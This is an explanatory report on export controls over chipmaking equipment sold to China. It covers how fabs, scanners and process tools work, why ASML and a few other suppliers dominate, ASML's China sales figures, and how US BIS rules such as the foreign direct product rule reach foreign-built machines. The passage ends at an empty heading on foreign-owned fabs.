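# Export controls on chipmaking equipment: which ASML, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials tools China can buy, and how upgrades reach TSMC

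## What machines does it take to make an advanced chip?

Export controls on chipmaking equipment are government restrictions on who may buy the machines that turn silicon wafers into computer chips. Most current controls concern China. A handful of companies, among them ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States, build the machines needed to make advanced chips, and all three governments limit what those companies may ship to Chinese buyers. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to block sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China, and a US rule extended the restrictions to many more kinds of equipment in October 2022.

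ASML, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials keep improving their machines and selling the improvements to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Whether this leaves Chinese chipmakers further behind depends partly on the export rules and partly on engineering. Withholding a machine hurts a factory only if it has no other way to do the same job, or only a slow and wasteful one.

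A new chip factory, or fab, costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and IAPS estimates that the machines account for 70% to 80% of that. Many of the machines cost $5 million to $10 million each, and the most expensive cost nearly $400 million.

### One layer, from film to finished pattern

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. The transistors, tiny electrical switches, sit at the bottom, and layers of metal wiring above connect them. Hitachi High-Tech's *Semiconductor manufacturing process* reduces the work to a cycle of laying down a film, printing a pattern on it, and cutting the film to that pattern, with each new layer built on top of the last.

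A deposition machine lays down the film, which may be a conductor, an insulator or a semiconductor. The newest transistors contain several horizontal sheets of silicon about 10 nanometers (billionths of a meter) apart, and the machine has to wrap metal evenly around every sheet. According to Applied Materials (2026), gaps or uneven patches in that metal alter how the transistor switches.

Next the wafer goes to a coater/developer, which covers the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, and bakes it. The machine began as separate coating and baking units, which manufacturers sold in the 1960s and linked in the 1970s, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Coater/developer*. In 1988 Tokyo Electron replaced the conveyor belt between the units with a robot arm.

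The coated wafer then enters the scanner, or lithography machine. Ultraviolet light picks up the circuit pattern from a plate called a reticle, and the scanner's optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. With positive resist, the more common kind, light makes the exposed areas soluble (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). The wafer then returns to the coater/developer, which washes those areas away and leaves a stencil.

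After printing the pattern in the resist, the fab uses measuring machines to check the width of the lines and how well they line up with the layer beneath. If the alignment is off, the fab can strip the resist and print again, but only before the next machine etches the film.

An etcher then removes the film wherever the resist leaves it bare. Dry etchers do this with gases, wet etchers with chemical baths. On some layers, an ion implanter then fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Cleaning machines remove the leftover resist and residue, and polishing machines flatten the surface where the next layer needs a level base. The fab measures the wafer again and sends it back for another film. Engineers call all the machines other than scanners, from deposition to measurement, process tools.

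Published counts of the steps in making a chip vary widely. ASML's *How microchips are made* gives hundreds of steps and up to 100 layers, while Li, also writing for ASML, gives thousands of steps. The Phoenix television station ABC15 reported up to 4,000 after visiting TSMC's fab in Arizona. The counts probably differ partly because the sources define a step differently. But Applied Materials counts more than 500 steps just to build the newest kind of transistor, before any of the wiring, so a count in the thousands seems more accurate for a leading-edge chip.

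An average wafer takes about 12 weeks to process and an advanced one takes 14 to 20 weeks, according to a 2021 industry figure cited in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026). Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys have sped up some of the calculations behind reticle patterns by 40 to 60 times, but this does little to shorten the process because a wafer still has to pass through every machine.

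### How small a scanner can print

The scanner sets the size of the features, and a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives its limit:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

In a row of identical lines separated by gaps as wide as the lines, the pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, and the half-pitch is the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else that affects the print, such as the resist and the way the light strikes the reticle. ASML gives the physical minimum for k1 as 0.25.

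With k1 at 0.3, a demanding but realistic value, the most advanced scanner still sold to China has a resolution of 0.3 × 193 / 1.35, or about 43 nanometers. The same calculation gives far smaller numbers for the other two kinds of scanner.

| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.3 | Half-pitch at the limit, k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 43 nm | about 36 nm |
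| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 12 nm | about 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 7 nm | about 6 nm |

DUV stands for deep ultraviolet. "Immersion" refers to a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that the numerical aperture could not exceed 1 without it. EUV, or extreme ultraviolet, has a wavelength about 14 times shorter, so it can print finer features despite its smaller aperture. It also requires an entirely different machine, because most materials, including lenses, absorb EUV light. The scanner works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, each coated with more than 100 layers and polished to within an atom's thickness. High-NA EUV uses larger mirrors to raise the aperture. Its optics shrink the image twice as much in one direction as in the other, so each exposure covers half the usual area.

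The last column of the table matters most for China. ASML rates its best immersion scanners at 38 nanometers, which implies a k1 of about 0.27. Chipmakers have spent two decades lowering k1 to that level, partly through computational lithography, in which software distorts the pattern on the reticle so that the blurred print comes out right. They can lower it very little further. Even with better software, one exposure with 193-nanometer light through water will not print lines much finer than 36 nanometers.

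Multi-patterning gets around the limit by building one dense layer in several rounds. Some methods expose interleaved patterns one after another, while others use extra deposition and etch steps to turn each printed line into two or more finer ones. The added steps take more machine time and create more chances for error.

Even the most advanced fabs use EUV for only some of a chip's patterns. Semiconductor Engineering's *How Overlay Keeps Pace With EUV Patterning*, from about 2022, says that a typical chip has 50 or more reticle patterns and that only the critical ones need EUV. DUV scanners print the others, both at TSMC and in China.

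### Overlay, throughput and yield

Fine lines are useful only if they are printed in the right place. Overlay is the error, measured in nanometers, in aligning one printed layer with another. When a metal contact lands partly off the wire beneath it, current flows through a smaller area, and the chip runs slower and uses more power. If the contact misses the wire completely, the circuit doesn't work. According to *Overlay Measurement*, a technical reference page, each pair of layers has its own tolerance, and a single bad pair can ruin the whole chip.

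The usual tolerance for overlay, the misalignment between a chip's layers, is about 30% of the feature size. Jan Mulkens, a senior engineer at ASML, told Semiconductor Engineering that leading chipmakers were holding overlay to between 2 and 2.5 nanometers on actual products. The scanner causes only part of that error. Van Gerven reports in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* that ASML's NXE:3800E EUV scanner achieves 0.9 nanometers between layers printed on different machines, compared with 1.1 for the previous model. Etching and wafer bowing add further errors. A fab may therefore run two to four overlay-measuring machines for every EUV scanner and use their readings to correct the scanner.

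Throughput is the number of wafers a machine processes per hour. Van Gerven gives 220 for the NXE:3800E and 160 for its predecessor at the same dose of light; a resist that needs more light slows both. A wafer must return to the scanner for every exposure, so if a chip needs 20 EUV exposures, the older machine completes the EUV work on 8 wafers an hour and the newer one on 11. Etchers and deposition machines also process each wafer repeatedly, and the slowest group of machines limits the whole fab's output. A chipmaker can add machines to that group if a supplier will sell them.

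Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is hard to keep high because small losses compound over so many steps. Suppose a chip goes through 4,000 steps and each step ruins 0.1% of the chips that still work. Fewer than 2% would work at the end. If each step ruined only 0.01%, about 67% would. No fab's yield follows this calculation exactly, because real defects cluster and many steps are harmless, but the compounding explains why chipmakers spend so much on cleaning and measurement.

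A defect a couple of nanometers across can make an advanced chip useless, according to ASML's *Measuring accuracy*. Electron-beam machines can find defects that small, but they work slowly, so fabs use faster optical machines for most of the checking. Defects ruin a larger share of the chips on a wafer when the chips are large. Ten stray particles might ruin ten chips whether the wafer holds thousands of small ones or a few dozen very large ones, such as AI processors.

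Yield also depends on how well people run the machines, and buying a scanner does not provide that skill. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that the company's new American fab had achieved higher yields than its plants in Taiwan.

A fab's output of good chips is the number of wafers it finishes, times the number of chips on each wafer, times the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Throughput limits how many wafers the fab finishes, and overlay errors, which are misalignments between a chip's layers, reduce the yield. A fab with poor yield can still make working chips, but it also pays to make the ones that fail.

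### What "7 nanometers" means

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, after a length, such as 7, 5, 3 or 2 nanometers, but no part of the chip has to be that length. *The Node Is Nonsense*, Moore's 2020 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, says that until the mid-1990s the name roughly matched both the half-pitch of the metal wires and the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off. Then gates began to shrink faster than wires, and the 130-nanometer node had 70-nanometer gates. Intel's 22-nanometer node, for which it redesigned its transistor in 2011, had gates 26 nanometers long and wires with a half-pitch of 40 nanometers.

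The pitch, or distance, between neighboring gates and the pitch between neighboring wires are more informative. The industry roadmap that Moore quotes gave these as 48 and 36 nanometers for the 5-nanometer node. A newer roadmap from the Belgian research center imec, described in Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), gives 48 and 22 for the 2-nanometer node. On these figures, the gate pitch did not change between the two nodes. The wires did move closer, and changes in circuit layout also packed in more transistors, so a lower node number still indicates a denser chip. But two companies' "7-nanometer" chips may differ in density or speed, and may have been made on different machines.

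Unlike node names, pitches can be used directly in the resolution formula. Wires at a 36-nanometer pitch have a half-pitch of 18 nanometers, which is easy for one EUV exposure but far too fine for one immersion exposure. At a 22-nanometer pitch, the half-pitch is 11 nanometers, below the 13-nanometer resolution that ASML quotes for its standard EUV scanners, so even a fab with EUV has to choose between multi-patterning and High-NA.

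### Why AI needs these chips, and who makes them

Training an AI model and running it for millions of users takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Logic chips do that arithmetic, and smaller transistors let them do more of it with the same electricity. Applied Materials' *The Angstrom Era Explained* (2026) projects that the AI processors now in development will each hold more than 300 billion transistors. A processor that fast spends much of its time waiting for data, and Always Be Curious identifies this wait as the real bottleneck, rather than the arithmetic. Chipmakers therefore put AI processors in the same package as high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips, the type computers use for working memory. A country that wants to build its own AI hardware needs fabs for both logic and memory.

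Six companies matter most here:

- TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. It served 534 customers in 2025 and began volume production at 2 nanometers that year, according to TSMC.
- SMIC, in Shanghai, is China's largest foundry and its most advanced maker of logic chips.
- Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics company in Shenzhen, designs the Ascend AI processors and depends on SMIC to manufacture them.
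- Hua Hong, also in Shanghai, is China's second-largest foundry and has mostly made older kinds of chips, such as those that manage power.
- CXMT, in Hefei, is China's main producer of DRAM.
- YMTC, in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, in stacks of well over 100 layers.

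## Who makes the machines, and why are there so few suppliers?

SMIC and TSMC run different generations of machines but buy most of them from the same few companies, nearly all of them American, Japanese or Dutch. For several kinds of machine, a single company has most of the world market. The shares below are approximate.

| Machine | Main suppliers | Market position |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML is the only maker |
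| DUV scanners | ASML; Nikon and Canon (Japan) | ASML had about 83% of all lithography sales in 2025, EUV included |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Tokyo Electron has about 90% |
| Etching | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials (US) | These three have most of the market |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International (Netherlands) | The leader depends on the type of film |
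| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US) | Applied Materials leads |
| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara (Japan) | Applied Materials leads |
| Cleaning | Screen (Japan), Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | Screen leads |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US), Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech (Japan), ASML | KLA has more than half |

Nikon and Canon are ASML's only established rivals in scanners. ASML's *Strategic report*, in its 2025 annual report, names them as its main competitors in DUV and notes that a weak yen can increase price competition. Canon's scanners use longer wavelengths than immersion machines do, so Nikon is the only established alternative for immersion. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 analysis from a Washington think tank, puts the combined Dutch and Japanese share of the 2019 scanner market above 99%.

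American companies are strongest in process tools. According to CSIS, the October 2022 US export rule covered 11 types of advanced machine that no company outside the United States could replace at the time.

A fab can have little choice of supplier even in a market with four of them. Applied Materials leads in deposition machines that knock atoms off a block of metal and onto the wafer, while ASM International leads in those that build a film one atomic layer at a time. A fab that needs one kind usually can't use the other instead.

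### The suppliers' suppliers

ASML had about 5,100 suppliers in 2025. It has relied on outside parts since 1984, when the Dutch companies Philips and ASM International founded it with too little money to make everything itself. It bought optics and motors and concentrated on designing and assembling the whole machine.

ASML gets all of its optics from Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany. According to longform.social, a blog that draws on ASML's annual report, ASML bought €4.4 billion of goods from Zeiss in 2025 and owns 24.9% of the business. That spending equals more than a quarter of the €15.4 billion total cost of sales reported in ASML's *Financial performance*. ASML warns in its annual report that if Zeiss could not maintain or expand its capacity, ASML would be "materially unable to conduct its business."

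Trumpf, another German company, makes the powerful laser that an EUV scanner uses to produce its light. The laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second and turns each into a plasma that emits EUV light. A Zeiss mirror collects the light and sends it into the scanner. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013 for about $2.55 billion, makes the source that generates the droplets and houses the plasma. Cymer also makes lasers for DUV scanners, and its main rival in DUV lasers is Gigaphoton, in Japan.

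The American contribution to EUV goes back further than Cymer. In 1999 ASML joined a consortium of Intel and other US chipmakers trying to turn research funded by the US Department of Energy into a working machine. To be admitted, ASML promised to open a research center in the United States and to buy 55% of the components for machines sold there from American suppliers. Dependence on American technology also gives Washington a legal claim over some Dutch machines. ASML reports that US licenses for foreign nationals on its staff to work on projects with controlled American items have become much harder to get.

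A Dutch scanner is full of German and American parts, and the coater/developer beside it usually comes from Japan's Tokyo Electron. According to CSIS, Japan also dominates production of the electron-beam machines that write reticles and the machines that shape silicon crystals into wafers, and it excels in the very pure chemicals that fabs use. The makers of process tools depend on ASML in turn, because a chipmaker that can't get scanners has little reason to order the rest of a production line. But a ban on EUV can increase demand for American and Japanese etching and deposition machines, because multi-patterning uses more of them.

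China has some leverage over this supply chain too. ASML lists the loss of raw materials among its business risks and notes that China has imposed export controls on certain minerals.

### Why so few companies compete

EUV is the extreme case. IAPS estimates that ASML needed €6 billion and 17 years of research to bring it to market. The total is 21 years if the count runs from 1997, when ASML began studying EUV, to 2018, when it shipped its first system for high-volume production.

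ASML's customers helped pay for the development of its EUV scanner. In 2012, when the machine was still years from regular use, ASML sold 23% of its shares to its three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Intel alone invested $4.1 billion and received a 15% stake. A company developing a competing EUV scanner would have needed equally rich and patient customers, and the three most obvious candidates had already invested in ASML.

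A new generation of machine can take years to develop, even for an experienced supplier. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, says the company worked for almost ten years before it delivered a High-NA scanner that met its full specification in 2025.

ASML's research spending has since grown, reaching €4.7 billion in 2025, or 14.4% of its sales. At that rate, it spends the estimated cost of developing EUV about every 15 months. Only a company with very large sales can afford this, since a rival with a tenth of ASML's revenue would have to spend about 1.4 times its own revenue to match it.

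An established supplier also earns money from machines it sold long ago, which a newcomer cannot do. About 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and their owners pay for repairs, parts and upgrades. ASML took in €8.2 billion from such work in 2025, considerably more than it spent on research.

A new toolmaker also has no customers' fabs to learn from. Some faults appear only after a machine has processed many thousands of wafers under production conditions, and no toolmaker can afford to run a leading-edge fab just to find them. By the end of 2025, ASML's customers had processed more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA scanners while ASML was still qualifying the design for high-volume manufacturing. ASML also has trouble hiring people who already understand its machines, because other industries rarely train engineers in the necessary skills, so a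 new company would have to train nearly all of its engineers itself.

Chipmakers have good reasons to avoid unfamiliar machines. Engineers tune each step to the steps around it. If a new etcher cuts slightly wider trenches, the deposition machine that fills them and the polisher after that may need different settings. Before using the new machine in production, the fab has to run test wafers and check that yield has not dropped. A full trial lasts as long as a wafer takes to pass through the fab, which can be more than three months. A lower price for one machine seldom makes up for months of testing and the risk of spoiled chips. Chinese fabs have a stronger reason to accept that risk because they can't be sure foreign suppliers will be allowed to keep selling to them.

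A newcomer also has few chances to make a first sale. ASML's two largest customers accounted for 38% of its revenue in 2025.

Still, ASML was once a newcomer itself, in a market led by Nikon and Canon. Its first product, the PAS 2000, moved wafers with oil pressure, tended to leak, and failed. The PAS 5500 of 1991 did much better. It was less precise than Nikon's machines, but technicians could replace its modules quickly on site, which reportedly won over IBM. By 2002 ASML was the world's largest lithography supplier. So a new company can overtake the leaders, though ASML took 18 years to do it, with much simpler machines than today's.

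For most established toolmakers, challenging a leader in another category is a bad investment. CSIS estimates that Dutch and Japanese companies would have had to spend billions or tens of billions of dollars to compete in the categories that American companies dominate, and might have won only a small, unprofitable share.

Once the October 2022 rule kept American companies out of part of the Chinese market, a Japanese or Dutch company might have developed replacements for their machines and sold them there without American competition. It could then have used the experience and income to challenge the Americans in other markets. In early 2023, CSIS roughly estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. It gave no detailed calculation for either figure. That difference explains why Washington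 wanted both governments to join the controls, which they agreed to do in January 2023.

Having so few suppliers is also a problem for buyers that face no export controls, because a chipmaker that can't get an EUV scanner from ASML has nowhere else to buy one and has to wait. In July 2026 ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 standard EUV scanners and 130 immersion scanners during the year. It planned to add about 30% to its EUV capacity in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. In October Fouquet said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and some customers were interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

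### How much do the suppliers sell to China?

China accounted for about 14% of ASML's sales in 2022. Two years later its share was 36.1%, and it has been falling since.

| Year | ASML's total sales | China's share | Approximate sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | 36.1% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | 29.1% | €9.5 billion |
| 2026, as forecast in October | €44–45 billion | about 20% | €9 billion |

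The last column gives China's spending, which is the product of the other two columns. Between 2024 and 2026, China's share falls by almost half, but its spending falls by only about an eighth. The share falls mostly because other customers buy far more, largely to make AI chips.

ASML had expected a steeper fall. In January 2026 it forecast total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, with China at about 20%, or roughly €7 billion to €8 billion. It later raised the total and kept the percentage. In July ASML attributed the additional Chinese demand mainly to makers of logic chips for the domestic market. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company still expected about 20% when it published its October results, and that Fouquet expected fab construction in China to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

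Press reports often give China a higher share of ASML's revenue than ASML's annual reports do for the same years. Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) reports that ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20% from 33% in 2025, but ASML's annual report puts the 2025 share at 29.1%. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* explains that the 33% is China's share of new machine sales, which exclude service and upgrades. By that measure, China's share was 41% in 2024. The 20% forecast is for total sales, so comparing it with 33% overstates the decline.

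ASML attributes the surge to a backlog. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, the company said it had "underserved" China before 2022 and then spent several years working through the orders that had piled up. Fear of future controls probably contributed too. CSIS reported in early 2023 that Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could before the rules tightened. ASML's lower forecast for 2026 fits either explanation. But sales of around €9 billion are still about three times what ASML sold to China in 2022, so Chinese demand has not returned to its earlier level.

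The large makers of process tools had a similar surge. Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron each made roughly 40% of their sales in China in their 2024 financial years. The share fell to about a third for the three American companies in 2025, still slightly higher than ASML's.

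## What do the US rules forbid, and how do they reach machines built abroad?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which machines need a license to go to China. A sale may need one because of the machine, the buyer, what the buyer makes, or the involvement of an American. Sellers have to check all four, because any one is enough.

### What makes a sale need a license

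BIS publishes a list of sensitive goods, the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of machine a code. Exporters need a license to ship the most advanced chipmaking machines on the list to any buyer in China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. Less specialized machines, which can help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones, need a license only for certain buyers or uses.

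The Entity List names companies and other organizations that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. A seller may need a license to send them even machines that other Chinese companies can buy without one. Huawei and SMIC are on the list.

BIS also restricts how a buyer may use a machine, even if the buyer is not on any list. A fab that makes advanced chips needs a license for every kind of American chipmaking machine, including decades-old designs. CSIS gives the example of SMIC in 2022. Under this end-use rule, SMIC's 14-nanometer fabs faced a "presumption of denial," close to a ban, on all American chipmaking machines. Its 28-nanometer fabs couldn't get the most advanced types either, but the rule let them buy general-purpose ones. SMIC is also on the Entity List, which adds separate requirements.

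The restriction applies to a building rather than a company. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), each building is a separate facility. If two buildings are physically connected so that chip production can run across them, and one makes advanced chips, BIS restricts both unless the seller can show that the other doesn't make advanced chips. Sellers often can't tell what a customer makes in a given building, and some asked BIS to name the advanced fabs publicly. BIS gave this as one reason for adding more companies to the Entity List.

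The other restricted use is making chipmaking equipment. A seller needs a license to send any item on the Commerce Control List to a Chinese company that will use it to develop or produce controlled types of this equipment. The rule also covers a part that another company first builds into a foreign-made component.

Finally, BIS requires "US persons" to get a license before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. US persons include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they are. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shows that the restriction also covers the most advanced types of machine, whoever the buyer is, including foreign equipment that isn't itself subject to US export law.

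BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular sale needs a license. Since January 2025 the regulations have stated explicitly that such letters may cover foreign-made goods outside the United States. A toolmaker may therefore face stricter rules than the published ones.

### What counts as an advanced chip

The end-use rule depends on a legal definition of an advanced chip, which BIS calls an "advanced-node integrated circuit." A chip qualifies if it meets any one of the criteria for its type.

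| Type of chip | Threshold in October 2022 | Threshold since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14 nanometers or less | Unchanged |
| NAND | 128 layers or more | Unchanged |
| DRAM | Half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less | Memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometers, or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

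The node names companies give their processes are unreliable, so the logic definition ties "16/14 nanometers" to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap and also covers every non-planar transistor. Non-planar transistors rise above the flat surface of the silicon, as nearly all leading-edge transistors have since the early 2010s.

BIS has rewritten the DRAM definition twice. In December 2024 it replaced the 18-nanometer half-pitch test with limits on cell area (0.0019 square micrometers) and density (0.288 gigabits per square millimeter). It had concluded that fabs could fit much more memory into each square millimeter without reaching that half-pitch, by making cells more compact or stacking chips. BIS had taken the new limits from a theoretical roadmap, and it soon found that the "18-nanometer" DRAM companies actually made had larger cells and lower density. In January 2025 it set the present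 limits, which brought in DRAM fabs that the December version had missed. The cell-area limit rose from the equivalent of a square about 44 nanometers on a side to one about 51 nanometers on a side.

The limit on through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked chips, targets high-bandwidth memory. Without this limit, a fab might avoid the rules by stacking ordinary DRAM.

The thresholds appear unchanged as of December 5, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the chip rule that took effect on November 19, lists no changes to them or to the equipment controls.

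### How the rules grew

The October 2022 rule restricted both AI chips and the machines for making them. It required a license to export the most advanced American machines to anywhere in China, created the end-use control on advanced fabs, and restricted the work of US persons. It also extended US law to some foreign-made AI chips and supercomputer parts, but not to foreign-made chipmaking machines.

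In October 2023 BIS issued separate rules for equipment and chips. The equipment rule added more types of machine and extended the license requirement from China to Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5. The chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), changed the performance limits for AI chips and was meant to stop buyers from getting around them through other countries.

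By late 2024, BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying machines built outside the United States with American technology, or with components that depended on it. On December 2 it extended US law to many of those machines. It also created new categories for less specialized equipment, restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, and applied a product's controls to the software keys that unlock it or renew its use. That day it also added 140 names to the Entity List. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), nine of the new entries and seven older ones carried special restrictions on foreign-made goods.

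The December package also added an exception that lets a listed fab that doesn't make advanced chips buy some older equipment, if BIS has named that fab as eligible. The seller has to notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the fab is not using the machine for advanced chips. Only one listed organization qualified at first.

The January 2025 rule changed the DRAM thresholds and again widened the US controls' reach over foreign machines. It also restricted hardware, software and know-how that improve the resolution or alignment of certain DUV scanners, so a supplier can't sell a permitted scanner and later upgrade it into a forbidden one.

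BIS has conceded that these rules are more complicated than a broad ban would be. It says the complexity comes from trying to restrict advanced chips without disrupting the supply of ordinary ones.

### The foreign direct product rule

The United States can easily regulate a machine that leaves an American port. To regulate one that has never been in the country, BIS relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule. There are several versions, each written for particular goods and buyers, but all of them follow the same steps:

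1. Ask how the item came about. It qualifies if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if a factory made it with essential equipment that is itself such a product. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* counts testing equipment as essential.
2. Ask where the item is going, or who is involved in the sale. The seller must know the answer or have reason to know it.
3. If the item meets both tests, it falls under US export law. The seller then checks whether this particular sale needs a license, because not all of them do.

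The two versions that BIS created for chipmaking machines in December 2024 are broader at the first step, because a machine also qualifies if it contains a part that US-derived equipment helped to make. A modern etcher or scanner contains many computer chips. Unless the seller can show otherwise, BIS presumes that any chip has passed through at least one American tool during its fabrication, packaging or testing, so a single chip is enough for the machine to qualify at this step.

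One of these versions covers the most advanced machines sent anywhere in China. The other covers a much wider range of equipment, but only for certain buyers. At first these were the 16 organizations that BIS had marked with "Footnote 5" in the Entity List. In January 2025 BIS extended the second version to any facility in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM, even if its owner is not on the list, but not to facilities that make only advanced NAND.

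The de minimis rule, an older way to reach foreign goods, depends on how much of a product is controlled American content, as the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) explains. Below a set percentage, US export controls normally don't apply. A $5 American chip in a $5 million machine would be far below any such limit. In December 2024 BIS therefore removed the minimum for the same machines and destinations, if the machine contains an American-made chip.

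### Why Dutch and Japanese shipments are exempt

A Dutch company that ships a machine from the Netherlands, or a Japanese company that ships one from Japan, generally needs no US license under the two equipment versions, because both countries are on BIS's list of exempt countries. BIS said it exempted the listed countries because their governments belong to international export control groups and can restrict key machines themselves. The exemption doesn't require them to refuse a sale, so if the Dutch government licenses a machine, Washington can't block the sale under either version. For the most advanced machines, BIS also exempts shipments from other countries that have adopted equivalent controls.

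Dutch and Japanese controls can replace American ones under an older de minimis provision. For certain immersion scanners going to fabs that make advanced logic, the provision removes the minimum share of US content needed for US rules to apply, unless the country that ships the scanner has put it on its own control list. Japan listed these scanners on July 23, 2023, and the Netherlands did so on September 9, 2024.

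The exemptions don't apply to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever it builds its machines. A Japanese toolmaker may also need a license for some equipment it ships from a factory in Singapore, which is not an exempt country. TIMEWELL notes that some other versions of the foreign direct product rule have no exception for Japan. One of these covers Entity List companies marked with Footnote 1, a label that BIS created for Huawei. A machine that a Japanese company can sell to one Chinese buyer without a US license may therefore need one if Huawei is involved in the sale.

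### An example: one etcher, two fabs

Suppose a company based in Singapore builds an etcher there for cutting the deep, narrow holes in DRAM. The holes are less than 40 nanometers wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. BIS places such machines in its milder category, so the countrywide control doesn't cover them. The etcher contains a small control chip that an American company designed and a Taiwanese fab made.

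The first customer is a Chinese fab on the Entity List with a Footnote 5 mark. The etcher is a type that the Footnote 5 version covers, and it contains a chip that BIS presumes was made with American tools. The seller also knows who the customer is, so the etcher falls under US law, and the sale needs a US license because the etcher is coming from Singapore. The chip's designer is American, but that makes little difference, since a Japanese-designed chip would probably have been made with American tools too. If the chip had come from a fab in Arizona, the United States would also have had a claim under the de minimis provision.

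The Singapore company can still apply for a license. Unless the fab's Entity List entry sets a different policy, BIS reviews the application case by case when a foreign machine that needs no US license can do the same job. An exempt Japanese etcher might be such a machine.

If the customer is a fab that is not on the Entity List but makes DRAM beyond the thresholds, the sale has needed a license since January 2025, just as for the listed fab. If the unlisted fab makes only older chips, the sale doesn't need a license, but an order for such a specialized machine should make the seller suspicious, and the seller has to investigate before shipping. A Japanese company could ship a similar etcher from Japan to either fab without a US license, though it might need a Japanese one.

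The older-chip fab might later sell the etcher to the listed one. This resale inside China would also need a US license, but BIS has little power to detect it. IAPS points out that BIS needs permission from the Chinese authorities to carry out inspections there.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

A company on the Entity List can set up a subsidiary under a new name. The subsidiary is a separate legal entity, and BIS may take months to notice and list it. According to IAPS, Huawei has used a large network of affiliated companies to get ASML immersion scanners that are still legal to sell to other Chinese buyers.

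In September 2025, BIS tried to cover listed companies' subsidiaries with a single rule. The affiliates rule automatically extended the restrictions on a listed company to any business at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. Sellers would have had to find out who owned their customers, as well as check whether the customers themselves were listed.

The affiliates rule was in effect for six weeks, from September 29 to November 9. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, BIS suspended it for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). In return, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China suspended the worldwide controls on rare earths that it had announced in October, and promised general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite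 to American users and their suppliers.

In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of the US-China trade truce. As of December 5, 2026, the rule remains suspended, but it will take effect again after January 10, 2027, unless BIS acts again.

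For chipmaking machines, the suspension matters most when a subsidiary says it makes only older chips, because the end-use rule applies anyway if the seller knows that the subsidiary's fab makes advanced ones. BIS also tells sellers to look closely at a new customer that shares senior managers or lead engineers with a listed company, or that orders a machine first customized for such a company. These warnings might help sellers spot some networks that the 50% rule would miss, such as companies that work for Huawei without belonging to it. But they depend on sellers being willing to ask questions that could lose them a sale.

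### Foreign-owned fabs in China

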